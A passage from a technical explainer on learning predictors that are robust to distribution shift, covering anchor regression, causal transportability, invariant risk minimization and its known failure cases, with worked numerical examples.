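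The coefficient is $4/3$ for least squares and approaches the causal effect of 1 as $\gamma$ grows. If $A$ has variance $v$ in the test domain, the test error is the same expression with $v$ in place of $\gamma$, so the best $\gamma$ is $v$.

| Variance of $A$ in the test domain | Error of least squares ($b=4/3$) | Error with $\gamma=9$ ($b=12/11$) | Error of the causal coefficient ($b=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
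| 1 (as in training) | 1.67 | 1.84 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.87 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.56 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.78 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 12.67 | 2.66 | 2 |

Least squares beats the causal coefficient until the variance of $A$ reaches 4. Anchor regression with $\gamma=9$ beats both when the variance is between about 2.7 and 20. The causal coefficient is the best of the three only for larger shifts.

### Which shifts the guarantee covers

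The match between the objective and the test error holds for linear systems in general. Suppose the anchor enters the equations through a term $MA$, where the matrix $M$ records which variables it moves and by how much. In the test domain, a shift $M\delta$ replaces this term, and $\delta$ is uncorrelated with the noise. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that for every $b$, the anchor regression objective equals the worst-case risk

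$$\sup_{\delta:\ \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]\,\preceq\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]}\ \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(Y-b^\top X)^2\big].$$

The condition under the supremum limits the mean square of the shift to $\gamma$ times its training value in every direction. Bühlmann states the result in this form, which allows random shifts. The result holds because the residual in a linear system is the sum of a noise part and a part proportional to the shift, and these are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add. The noise part's mean square is the same in training and test, while the shift part's can grow by a factor of at most $\gamma$. Least squares is the case $\gamma=1$, so it is already optimal against shifts as large as those in the training data.

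Anchor regression protects only against shifts in directions in which the anchor moved the training data. If the training hospitals differ in their patients' ages but have identical laboratories, no value of $\gamma$ protects against new laboratory equipment. When the anchor is the name of the domain, the method also uses only differences in averages between domains. In the earlier model where domains differ in the variance of the symptom's noise, every domain has the same averages. The penalty is then zero for every predictor, and anchor regression gives the pooled least-squares solution whatever $\gamma$ is.

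On the other hand, the theorem still holds if the anchor acts on the label or on a hidden confounder, which would invalidate it as an instrument. The safest coefficient may then be far from the causal one. Suppose $A$ moves $H$ instead of $X$ in the example:

$$H\leftarrow A+N_H,\qquad X\leftarrow H+N_X,\qquad Y\leftarrow X+H+N_Y.$$

The residual is now $(2-b)(A+N_H)+(1-b)N_X+N_Y$. Only $b=2$ removes the influence of $A$, and its error is 2 however much $A$ varies. The causal coefficient is still 1, but its error is $2+v$. At $v=9$ that is 11, compared with 2.56 for least squares. The fully invariant coefficient differs from the causal one here because the shift affects the label by a route other than the recorded feature.

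The user can set $\gamma$ from an estimate of how large future shifts will be, or hold out some training domains and choose the value with the lowest worst-case error on them. The user can also choose $\gamma$ by picking a quantile of the error to minimize, which requires no causal model. If $X$, $Y$ and $A$ are jointly Gaussian, the objective equals a quantile of the expected squared error given the anchor, and $\gamma$ is the same quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For example, $\gamma\approx3.84$ minimizes the 95th percentile of this error over anchor values. That percentile is taken over the training distribution of anchors, so the 95% does not carry over to more extreme domains.

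Comparing different values of $\gamma$ can also reveal confounding. In the original example, the coefficient is 3/2 at $\gamma=0$ and approaches 1 as $\gamma$ increases. If $H$ did not affect $Y$, the coefficient would be 1 for every $\gamma$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that when the coefficients are the same at both extremes, they are the total causal effects of the features and no hidden variable confounds them. Their proof assumes, among other things, that an anchor acts directly on every feature and that no influences cancel exactly.

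### What a causal graph adds

Anchor regression infers the possible shifts from the training domains. A causal graph can also express knowledge about shifts that have not happened yet, such as the planned replacement of a scanner. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim began developing transportability, a theory for this purpose, in 2011. *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024) applies it to prediction in unseen domains.

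The theory uses selection diagrams. To compare two domains, one takes the causal graph and adds a node $S$ with an arrow to every variable whose equation or noise might differ between them:

```
X₁ → Y → X₂ ← S
```

This diagram has no arrow from $S$ to $Y$ or $X_1$ because we assume that only the symptom's equation can change.

A set of features predicts the label stably if it blocks every path between $S$ and $Y$ in the diagram. A feature in the set blocks any path that passes through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that feature. Such a meeting point blocks the path as long as neither it nor any of its effects is in the set. In the diagram above, two arrows meet at $X_2$, so $\{X_1\}$ is stable and $\{X_1,X_2\}$ is not. If $S$ pointed to $X_1$ instead, $\{X_1,X_2\}$ would be stable too, because $X_1$ would block the only path.

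Without hidden confounders, there is a single best stable set. It contains all the features except the direct effects of the label whose equations may change and everything those effects influence. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) names this set the stable blanket. The paper also describes a method for ranking features without a graph, designed to put the members of the stable blanket at the top.

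Kostin and colleagues put numbers on their skin cancer example. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be causes and $X_3$ and $X_4$ symptoms, with $Y\leftarrow X_1+X_2+N_Y$ and each symptom equal to $Y$ plus its own noise. All noise terms have variance 1. In the test domain, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each shift by an amount $m$, while the equation for $X_4$ stays the same. Predictors trained on unlimited data have these errors:

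| Features used | Error in the test domain |
|---|---|
| Direct causes: $X_1,X_2$ | 1 |
| Stable blanket: $X_1,X_2,X_4$ | 1/2 |
| All four | $1/3+m^2/9$ |

Using the unshifted symptom halves the causal predictor's error at no risk, provided the graph is correct about $X_4$. Using all four features reduces the error further when $m$ is below about 1.22, so even the stable blanket excludes useful information when shifts are small.

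Hidden confounding makes the choice harder. Even if we know the full graph and which equations change, there may be as many as $2^{d/4}$ stable sets that cannot be enlarged without losing stability, where $d$ is the number of features. With 40 features, that is up to 1,024 sets.

A model's predictions can also become unstable when it summarizes its features. Suppose that in every hospital, 80% of patients with only finding 1 are sick, compared with 20% of those with only finding 2. A model that records the two findings separately can make stable predictions. If it records only how many findings a patient has, the share of sick patients among those with exactly one can be anything between 20% and 80%, depending on the hospital's mix of the two groups. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give a general version of this example. A neural network that compresses its input could have the same problem.

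### Combining pieces from different domains

A graph can make good prediction possible even if the relation the learner needs was different in every training domain. Take two hospitals with different scanners and different patients:

| | Prevalence of pneumonia | Finding present, if sick | Finding present, if healthy | Chance of pneumonia given the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 30% | 50% | 20% | 52% |
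| Hospital B | 2% | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| New hospital | as at A | as at B | as at B | 77% |

The new hospital serves the same kind of population as A and has the same scanner as B. The learner can take the prevalence from A and the accuracy of the finding from B, and combine them by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{0.30\times0.80}{0.30\times0.80+0.70\times0.10}\approx 0.77.$$

Any method that searches for an invariant relation between the finding and the disease would fail here, because that relation differs between the two training hospitals. ERM on equal numbers of patients from both would estimate 41%. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call a representation, meaning any summary of the features, *transportable* if the diagrams and the training distributions determine the expected label given that summary in the test domain. Both invariance and recombination can make a representation transportable.

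They tested the idea on randomly generated causal models in which this kind of recombination was possible. ERM did only slightly better than guessing, and more data did not help. A predictor based on the best invariant representation did better, and the one that recombined information from the training domains did best once it had enough data. The comparison favours recombination in one respect, because that method was given the true diagram.

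Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also ask what a learner can do without a diagram. They assume that any equation that was the same across all training domains stays the same in the test domain, and that invariances in the data reflect the causal structure rather than coincidence. Under these assumptions, a representation is transportable if and only if the expected label given that representation is the same in all training domains. This result justifies methods that search for invariance, but these methods give up a lot, because the assumptions allow the test domain to be identical to any of the training domains. In the hospital example, the new hospital could be just like A or just like B, so the data no longer determine a single answer.

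The assumption that equations stable across the training domains stay stable in the test domain is also easy to violate. Suppose the two training domains in the example by Kostin and colleagues differ only in $X_1$. Invariant causal prediction then returns only $X_1$, which is a true direct cause. But a predictor that uses only $X_1$ has an error of $2+m^2$ in the test domain, because $X_2$ shifts there and shifts the label too.

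### When the training data leave the risk undetermined

The graph and the data together often don't determine a predictor's risk in the test domain, but it may be possible to bound it. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) formulates this as bounding an expected value in the test domain, given the training distributions and the selection diagrams. If the value is a classifier's expected loss, the upper bound is its worst-case risk.

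Suppose the new hospital has the same prevalence as A, 30%, but nobody knows anything about its scanner. A rule that diagnoses pneumonia whenever the finding is present could have any error rate from 0 to 100%. Calling everyone healthy is wrong for 30% of patients, so it has the lower worst-case error. If the hospital is known to have one of the two scanners, the rule's error is 29% with A's scanner and 13% with B's. The rule now has the slightly lower worst-case error, although its actual error is still uncertain.

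Realistic problems have too many possible test domains to list. One solution is a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner proposes a classifier, and the adversary searches for a causal model that fits the training data and the diagrams but under which the classifier does badly in the test domain. The learner then minimizes the largest risk over all the test domains found so far. The game ends when the adversary can no longer noticeably raise that risk.

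*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies a related problem for linear models with hidden confounders. If the test domain shifts in directions that never varied in training, several sets of model parameters $\theta$ can fit the training data and imply different worst-case risks. The paper therefore evaluates a predictor by

$$\sup_{\theta\ \text{consistent with the training data}}\ R_{\text{rob}}(b;\theta),$$

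where $R_{\text{rob}}(b;\theta)$ is the worst-case risk over the allowed shifts if $\theta$ is true.

The anchor example shows how this can change which predictor is best. Suppose $A$ was always zero in training, so that the data contain no shift in $X$. Least squares then gives a coefficient of 3/2. If the data are Gaussian, any causal effect $\beta$ fits them, because hidden confounding can account for the rest of the correlation. If a shift of variance $v$ now acts on $X$, the error is

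$$1.5+2(b-1.5)^2+v(\beta-b)^2.$$

Suppose the learner knows only that $\beta$ lies between $-2$ and $2$. At $v=9$, the worst-case error is 112 for the least-squares coefficient, 83 for a coefficient of 1 (the true causal effect), and 42 for a coefficient of 0, which ignores $X$. A coefficient of 0 has the lowest worst-case error whenever $v$ is at least 1.5. The causal coefficient looks worse than ignoring $X$ only because the learner cannot tell that it is causal. A different limit on $\beta$ could change which coefficient is best.

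The paper reports that the ranking of robust methods changes drastically when the risk is only partly identified. An evaluation whose training domains already contain every kind of shift could therefore be misleading about which methods to trust. The paper's own estimator often outperformed other invariance-based methods on real data, but it is proven optimal only for linear models.

### Invariance given an unobserved variable

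The methods so far look for recorded features, or summaries of them, that predict the label stably. With a hidden confounder there may be none. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, place the invariance elsewhere. They assume that the label depends in the same way on the features and an unobserved variable $U$ in every domain, and split the prediction into two steps:

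$$P^e(y\mid x)=\sum_u P^e(u\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,u).$$

The factor $P^e(u\mid x)$, called abduction, is used to infer the unobserved variable and may change between domains, while the factor $P(y\mid x,u)$, called deduction, stays the same.

The earlier example of sun exposure and skin type fits this form. Suppose heavy exposure leads to skin cancer in 10% of people with fair skin and 1% of people with dark skin, in every country. If 20% of heavily exposed people have fair skin in one country and 80% in another, their cancer rates are 2.8% and 8.2%. The rate in any third country must lie between 1% and 10%. But the learner is given only the 2.8% and the 8.2%. Many combinations of the two factors fit those figures, and they imply different limits for the third country.

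Jalaldoust and Bareinboim make the search for such combinations manageable by assuming that both factors are simple functions of the features computed by a trained neural network. A "representation transplant" is a linear change to these features that alters what they indicate about $U$ but leaves the deduction step unchanged. In the game described above, the adversary uses transplants to construct possible test domains.

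The resulting classifier provably has the lowest possible worst-case risk over all test domains that fit the assumptions. The proof assumes unlimited training data and a perfect search by both players. It also assumes that every transplanted set of features corresponds to a case that could occur in the other domain. The learner can check this last condition between training domains but not for the test domain. If the condition fails slightly, the best achievable worst-case risk rises in proportion to the size of the failure.

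The experimental results are mixed. In one test, the classifier had to identify digits whose colour agreed with the label in training but usually disagreed with it in the test domain. It reached 76% accuracy, while 14 other methods were close to 10%. However, many versions of the classifier saved during training misclassified 35–42% of cases in the training domains and only 22–30% in the test domain. A classifier that used only the digit's shape would have the same error rate in both, so these versions were probably still using colour, but in reverse. On object images, the classifier's average accuracy was higher than ERM's on OfficeHome (69.3% against 66.5%) but lower on PACS (84.6% against 85.5%). Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that the drawing style in PACS may also change the deduction step, a change that their assumptions rule out.

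### A few labelled cases from the test domain

A hospital that cannot determine which feature sets are stable may still be able to label a few of its own patients, which turns the problem into one of adaptation. In June 2026, Kostin and colleagues asked how much causal knowledge helps in this case.

The setting is linear regression with $d$ features, plentiful training data and $n$ labelled test cases. Causal knowledge consists of $K$ candidate feature sets that might be stable, each of which gives a predictor fitted to the training data. Without the candidates, the learner could fit a predictor to the test cases alone, with an excess error (the error above that of the best linear predictor) of order $d/n$. It could also pick the candidate with the lowest average error on the test cases, but the standard guarantee for this allows an error above the best candidate's of order $\sqrt{\log K/n}$.

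Their own procedure divides the test cases into two halves:

1. Fit a new predictor to one half, and discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from it. If no candidate survives, use the new predictor.
2. On the other half, combine the surviving candidates into a weighted average and discard those too far from the average. Repeat this step until the set of candidates stops changing or none would remain.

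The excess error is never worse than order $d/n$, so using the candidates does no serious harm. If one candidate is nearly optimal and the others are worse by at least about $\log K/n$, the procedure does as well as that candidate. With 1,024 candidates and 200 test cases, and ignoring constants, $\log K/n$ is 0.035, while $\sqrt{\log K/n}$ is 0.19. The result requires bounded data, features that vary enough in every direction, and a number of test cases that grows slightly faster than $d$. This minimum number of test cases does not depend on the target error.

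A rough calculation shows why such small gaps are detectable. Suppose one predictor is optimal and another has an error larger by $\Delta$. Their predictions then differ by about $\sqrt\Delta$ on a typical case, so the difference between their squared errors also fluctuates by about $\sqrt\Delta$. Averaging over $n$ cases reduces this fluctuation to about $\sqrt{\Delta/n}$, which is smaller than $\Delta$ once $\Delta$ exceeds $1/n$.

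Below that level, no method can reliably exploit the candidates. Kostin and colleagues prove this for two candidates and unlimited training data. If the gap is smaller than a constant divided by $n$, any method that picks one of the two will, in some domains, incur the worse candidate's error with at least some fixed probability. Methods that combine the candidates, or ignore them, can still have an excess error of at least $\Delta/8$. For larger collections, it remains open whether the factor $\log K$ is necessary. When two candidates are this close, choosing the worse one increases the error only slightly, by at most the gap.

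Large shifts make the choice easier. In linear models where a shift moves the averages, the error of a stable feature set stays the same, while the error of an unstable one generally grows with the square of the shift. Rejecting the unstable sets therefore takes fewer test cases, though still at least the minimum number the theorem requires.

In simulations of the skin cancer example, the training domains differed only in $X_1$, which left eight candidate sets, all containing $X_1$. The procedure used all four features when shifts were small and the stable blanket when they were large. At medium shifts, with four labelled cases, it could not reliably reject the unstable candidates and did worse than the stable blanket. Eight cases made the excess error much smaller. A larger shift does not help to distinguish the stable blanket from the direct causes alone, because their errors remain 1/2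 and 1, respectively.

Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of candidate feature sets, but with real data the list may stay long. In one experiment, Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others. Invariant causal prediction accepted no feature set, which they attribute to many unobserved variables, so they had to use all 512 subsets of the nine genes as candidates.

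## Invariant risk minimization: its guarantee and its failures

The methods in the last two sections select from a list of measurements, such as a patient's age or the activity of a gene. Images and texts do not come with such a list. A chest X-ray may have hundreds of thousands of pixels, but no single pixel is a cause or a symptom of pneumonia, and what a pixel shows changes when the patient moves slightly. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation operates between the real-world things that a camera records, not between pixels. A learner therefore has to construct useful features from the pixels before it can determine which are stable.

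"Invariant Risk Minimization" gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network can do well in training by looking at the background. It then fails on cows standing on a beach. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, the difference suggests that grass is an unstable feature. Researchers usually pool and shuffle their training examples, which destroys this information.

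### One classifier for every domain

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits a predictor into two parts. A representation $\varphi$ computes features from the input, and a classifier $w$ turns these features into a prediction. The representation must allow one classifier to be optimal in every training domain at once:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\varphi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

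For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), the constraint means that the expected label given $\varphi(X)$ is the same in all training domains, for all values of $\varphi(X)$ that they share. This is the weaker form of invariance, which concerns only the mean of the label given the features.

The objective has two levels because each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own. To check a single representation, one would have to find the best classifier for it in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues made the problem manageable in four steps:

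1. They replaced the constraint with a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for how far $w$ is from optimal in each domain.
2. They restricted $w$ to linear functions and measured how badly it violates the equations that the best least-squares weights satisfy. The distance between $w$ and the best weights would be a poor measure. Take the model $X_1\to Y\to X_2$ with $\sigma^2=10$, and let the representation be $(X_1,\,cX_2)$. At $c=0.01$ it is almost the right one, but the best weight on its second component is 91. The distance therefore explodes near the correct answer, $c=0$.
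3. They fixed $w$. Otherwise, the learner could shrink the representation and enlarge $w$ to match, which reduces the penalty without changing any prediction.
4. They set $w$ to the number 1, so that $\varphi$ outputs the prediction itself. They proved that for linear predictors this loses nothing compared with a longer vector of weights.

The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\varphi}\ \sum_e\Big(R^e(\varphi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\varphi)\big\|^2\Big).$$

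The IRMv1 penalty is zero if multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error in any domain. With squared error, the gradient with respect to this multiplier is $2\,\mathbb{E}^e[\varphi(X)(\varphi(X)-Y)]$ in domain $e$. The penalty therefore depends on only one number per domain, whereas invariant least squares uses the correlation between the residuals and every feature in use.

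In the model with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, this single number is enough to distinguish $X_1$ from the ERM predictor. The ERM predictor, with weights of 1/16 and 15/16, has a gradient of 0.59 in the first domain and −0.59 in the second. These gradients cancel in the pooled data, as they must at ERM's minimum, but the IRMv1 penalty adds their squares, which do not cancel. The only linear predictors with zero penalty in both domains are $X_1$ and the constant zero, and $X_1$ has the lower error. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 41, $X_1$ has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM predictor.

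Many later methods build on this penalty, according to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025). Researchers have developed them mostly for classifying images or tabular data. Cheng et al. (2026) write in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* that nobody had adapted the main ones to fine-tuning text-generating models.

### The linear theorem

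Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the label depends linearly on hidden stable variables $Z_1$:

$$Y^e=\gamma^\top Z_1^e+\varepsilon^e,\qquad X^e=S(Z_1^e,Z_2^e).$$

The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$. The unstable variables $Z_2^e$ may correlate in any way with both $Z_1^e$ and the noise. The learner sees only the $d$ inputs in $X$, which mix the two groups of variables through an unknown matrix $S$, but some linear function of $X$ must recover $Z_1$. These assumptions don't require a causal graph or Gaussian data.

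Suppose a linear representation of rank $r$ (one that keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs) allows one classifier to be optimal in all training domains. The theorem says that this classifier is then optimal in every domain of the model if there are more than

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

training domains and they differ enough. To differ enough, they must satisfy

$$\dim\operatorname{span}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[X^eX^{e\top}\big]x-\mathbb{E}\big[X^e\varepsilon^e\big]\Big\}_e>d-r\quad\text{for every non-zero }x.$$

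Roughly speaking, each new domain then removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions. Two random halves of one dataset do not count as two domains, because they have the same distribution. The cases where the condition fails exactly have measure zero, but nearly identical domains could still cause problems in a finite sample.

With 10 inputs, the theorem requires more than 7 domains for a representation of rank 5 and more than 19 for one of rank 1. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a representation of rank 5 would require more than 935 domains. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments.

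Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that no result links the rank of the learned representation to the training objective. If the rank is low, there may be too few domains for the IRM theorem to apply.

### Too few domains

Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed IRM for classification in a model where they could work out exactly when it succeeds. The label $y$ is 1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. It determines the means of $d_c$ stable features $z_c$ and $d_e$ unstable features $z_e$:

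$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2I),\qquad x=f(z_c,z_e).$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ differ between domains. The learner has unlimited data and sees $x$, from which it can in principle recover all the features.

If $f$ is linear, IRM's guarantee depends on whether the training domains outnumber the unstable features. If they do, then apart from degenerate cases every non-trivial linear solution that meets IRM's constraint uses only stable features. With 5 stable and 5 unstable features, 6 domains are therefore enough, whereas the earlier theorem requires 8 for a representation of rank 5. If the domains do not outnumber the unstable features, and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some solution that uses unstable features meets the constraint and has a lower training error than the best stable predictor. IRM minimizes training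 error among the solutions that meet its constraint, so its solution then uses unstable features.

A predictor that uses unstable features can still satisfy IRM's invariance condition. Suppose both classes are equally common and two unstable features, each with variance 1, have class means of ±(2, 1) in one training domain and ±(1, 2) in the other. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum divided by $\sqrt2$ has variance 1 and class means of ±2.12 in both domains. The same classifier on this sum is therefore optimal in both.

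| Features used | Accuracy in both training domains | Accuracy when the unstable means reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature with mean ±1 and variance 1 | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of the unstable features | 98% | 2% |
| Both | 99% | 7% |

IRM with a linear representation and linear ERM both select the predictor in the last row. Swapping the two unstable features turns one domain into the other, so the best weights on the pooled data are equal for both features. IRM has no advantage over ERM here, even with unlimited data.

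In a third domain with means ±(3, 1), the sum has a mean of ±2.83, and the best weight on it is a third higher than in the other two domains, so the sum is no longer invariant. No weighted sum of the unstable features has the same mean in all three domains unless both weights are zero, so only the stable feature passes. But an image classifier may have hundreds of unstable features available, and excluding them this way could require data from hundreds of hospitals, which few hospital networks have.

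### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that enough diverse domains would also suffice for nonlinear representations, but they could not prove it. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a nonlinear representation can appear invariant in the training domains without being invariant in other domains.

They construct a representation that outputs only the stable features for cases close to a training domain's class means, and all the features for other cases. The classifier gives these features the weights that ERM would choose. If the unstable features have variance 1, "close" means within a distance of $\sqrt{\epsilon\,d_e}$, for some $\epsilon>1$. The share of training cases outside this region is at most

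$$p=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac18\,d_e\min\{\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2\}\Big),$$

and the penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$. With 100 unstable features and $\epsilon=2$, $p$ is about four in a million. On nearly all training data, the predictor is identical to the best stable one, and no realistic sample would reveal the difference.

When a test domain's means are far enough from the training means, nearly every case falls outside the region, so the predictor behaves like ERM. It is wrong on at least about 97% of cases if the unstable features' relation to the label also reverses strongly enough and the training domains were fairly similar to each other. The same construction makes several alternatives to IRM fail.

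This existence result shows that a predictor can nearly optimize the penalized objective without being invariant, but it does not show that training a network would produce such a predictor. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction needs domains that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorize them.

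Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training domains covered all possible domains, ERM could be expected to do as well as IRM. This is plausible if the training domains cover every possible relation between features and label, but covering every possible input is not enough. Kamath and colleagues describe a problem with two binary features, in which all four possible inputs occur in every domain. The label agrees with the first feature in 75% of cases in every domain, and with the second in 90% of cases in one training domain and 80% in the other. ERM uses the second feature and is wrong 90% of the time in a domain where that feature agrees with the label in only 10% of cases. Both IRM and its linear version use the first feature and are wrong 25% of the time.

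### The gap between IRMv1 and IRM

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that using only linear classifiers could allow non-invariant predictors. They expected the error term in the objective to eliminate these, but left the question open. Kamath and colleagues found a counterexample by changing the numbers in the two-feature problem.

Suppose the label and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each take the value 1 or −1. $X_1$ disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every domain. $X_2$ disagrees with it in a share $\beta$ of cases, where $\beta$ is 20% in one training domain and 25% in the other. The full version of IRM chooses the stable predictor $0.8X_1$. If the classifier must be linear, the best solution is instead a predictor that outputs $0.956X_1$ when the features agree and $0.294X_1$ when they disagree.

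| Predictor | Loss at $\beta=0.2$ | Loss at $\beta=0.25$ | Loss in a test domain with $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The loss is half the squared error. The third predictor is not invariant. When it outputs 0.294, the average label is 0.38 in the first domain and 0.50 in the second, so the output is too low in both. When it outputs 0.956, the averages are 0.946 and 0.929, so the output is slightly too high in both. These errors cancel in each domain when weighted by the size of the output and how often it occurs. Multiplying all predictions by a constant would therefore not reduce the loss in either domain, so the penalty is zero.

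Adding training domains does not solve this problem as long as $\beta$ stays below 0.28 in all of them. Increasing $\lambda$ does not help either. As $\lambda$ grows from zero to infinity, IRMv1 moves from the ERM solution to the third predictor, and the test loss rises from 0.28 to 0.38. The higher loss comes only from the predictor's confidence, because ERM and both versions of IRM always predict the sign of $X_1$.

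The full version of IRM can fail even when it correctly identifies every invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two invariant predictors, $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$. Each feature, taken alone, has the same relation to the label in every domain, but the distribution of $X_2$ changes. The loss of $0.3X_1$ is 0.47 in every domain. The loss of $0.3X_2$ is $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between −1/6 and 1/3, because $X_2$ is more often zero, and therefore uninformative, when $\theta$ is high. If $\theta$ is negative in all training domains, $0.3X_2$ has the lower training loss, so IRM chooses it. Its loss approaches 0.50 in the worst domain, which is no better than always predicting zero.

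IRM is also harder to apply to finite samples, because sampling noise leaves hardly any predictor exactly invariant in the data. In an example with three domains, $X_1$ disagrees with the label in 25% of cases in each domain, and $X_2$ in 10%, 20% and 30%. IRM with a linear classifier finds the stable predictor. If the rates for $X_1$ are instead 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes for $X_2$, only the constant zero predictor satisfies the invariance constraint. A moderate $\lambda$ allows for such noise, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

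They also show when invariance carries over to new domains. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and their probabilities are analytic functions of some parameters, meaning that their behaviour in any small region determines them everywhere. Then almost any two domains are enough to identify all predictors that are invariant in the full sense. For the linear version, the proof needs a continuum of training domains. If the probabilities are merely continuous, even a continuum may not be enough, because the probabilities can behave differently outside the range seen in training.

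### A game between classifiers

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, avoid the restriction to linear classifiers. They give each training domain its own classifier and use the average of all the classifiers for prediction. During training, they adjust one classifier at a time to reduce the error in its own domain. The process is in equilibrium when no such adjustment reduces the error further.

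"Invariant Risk Minimization Games" proves that the predictors obtained at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors in IRM's sense. With the other classifiers fixed, changing one can turn the average into any classifier in the class, so at equilibrium the average must already be optimal in every domain. Conversely, if one classifier is optimal in every domain, giving each domain a copy of it produces an equilibrium. The proof requires that sums and multiples of classifiers also belong to the class, which holds for linear functions and for a common type of neural network if its depth is unlimited.

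The guarantee of the linear theorem also holds for the game, but the game needs many domains, as IRM does. In the example with two unstable features and two domains, the sum of these features also gives an equilibrium.

### Equal risks and other conditions

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, replace the requirement of a shared optimal classifier with a simpler one. Their method, REx, tries to make the predictor's risk the same in all $m$ training domains. The variant they recommend minimizes

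$$\sum_{e=1}^m R^e(f)+\beta_{\mathrm{R}}\operatorname{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big),$$

where $\beta_{\mathrm{R}}$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the risk hardly changes between the training domains, it should also change little when the same kinds of shift become larger. To equalize the risks, REx may have to accept a higher error in the easiest domain.

For linear structural causal models, equal risks across domains can provably identify the causal weights. All causes of the label must be among the features, the label's noise must be the same in every domain, and the domains must include interventions that set each feature to three different values. With 40 features, this means 120 interventions. The risk of a linear predictor is a quadratic function of the value to which an intervention sets a feature. A non-constant quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so if the risk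 is equal at three settings of a feature, it does not depend on the setting. Only the causal weights achieve this for every feature.

REx does badly if the label is noisier in some domains than in others. In the model with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, the causal predictor $X_1$ has risks of 10 and 20. The only linear predictor with equal risks is $X_2$, whose error is just the symptom's noise, with variance 1 in both domains. Requiring exactly equal risks therefore selects the symptom over the cause. But REx can help when only the distribution of the features changes. All predictors based on the full input are then invariant in IRM's sense, so IRM offers no improvement over ERM, while REx gives more weight to domains where the model does badly.

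Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure of IRMv1 to how it links the domains. Full IRM compares the average label at each output with a function of that output that is the same in every domain. IRMv1 compares two averages over all outputs, and both can change from domain to domain, so meeting its condition in two domains does not imply that anything is the same in both. Huh and Baidya instead propose requiring $\mathbb{E}^e[f(X)Y]$ to be equal in all training domains. For linear predictors, they prove that this removes all unstable features if there are more domains than unstable features and the domains differ enough.

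In the counterexample of Kamath and colleagues, let $a$ be the size of the output when the two features agree and $b$ its size when they disagree. Then $\mathbb{E}^e[f(X)Y]=(0.9-\beta)\,a+(\beta-0.1)\,b$. Huh and Baidya's condition requires this value to be the same in every domain. When $\beta$ varies, that is possible only if $a=b$, so the predictor cannot use $X_2$. But Huh and Baidya also assume that the label has the same distribution in every domain. This assumption fails in the model with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, where even the causal predictor violates their condition because $\mathbb{E}[X_1Y]=\sigma^2$.

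The table shows what each method selects in the three running examples, assuming unlimited data and strict enforcement of its condition.

| Training domains | IRMv1 | REx | Huh and Baidya |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1\to Y\to X_2$ with $\sigma^2=10$ and $20$ | the cause | the symptom | not the cause |
| Two binary features, $\beta=0.2$ and $0.25$ | both features | the stable feature | the stable feature |
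| One stable and two unstable Gaussian features, two domains | all three features | all three features | all three features |

No method succeeds in all three examples. In the first two, the right choice depends on what varies between the domains, which a learner may not know. The third has too few domains.

### Removing the unstable directions

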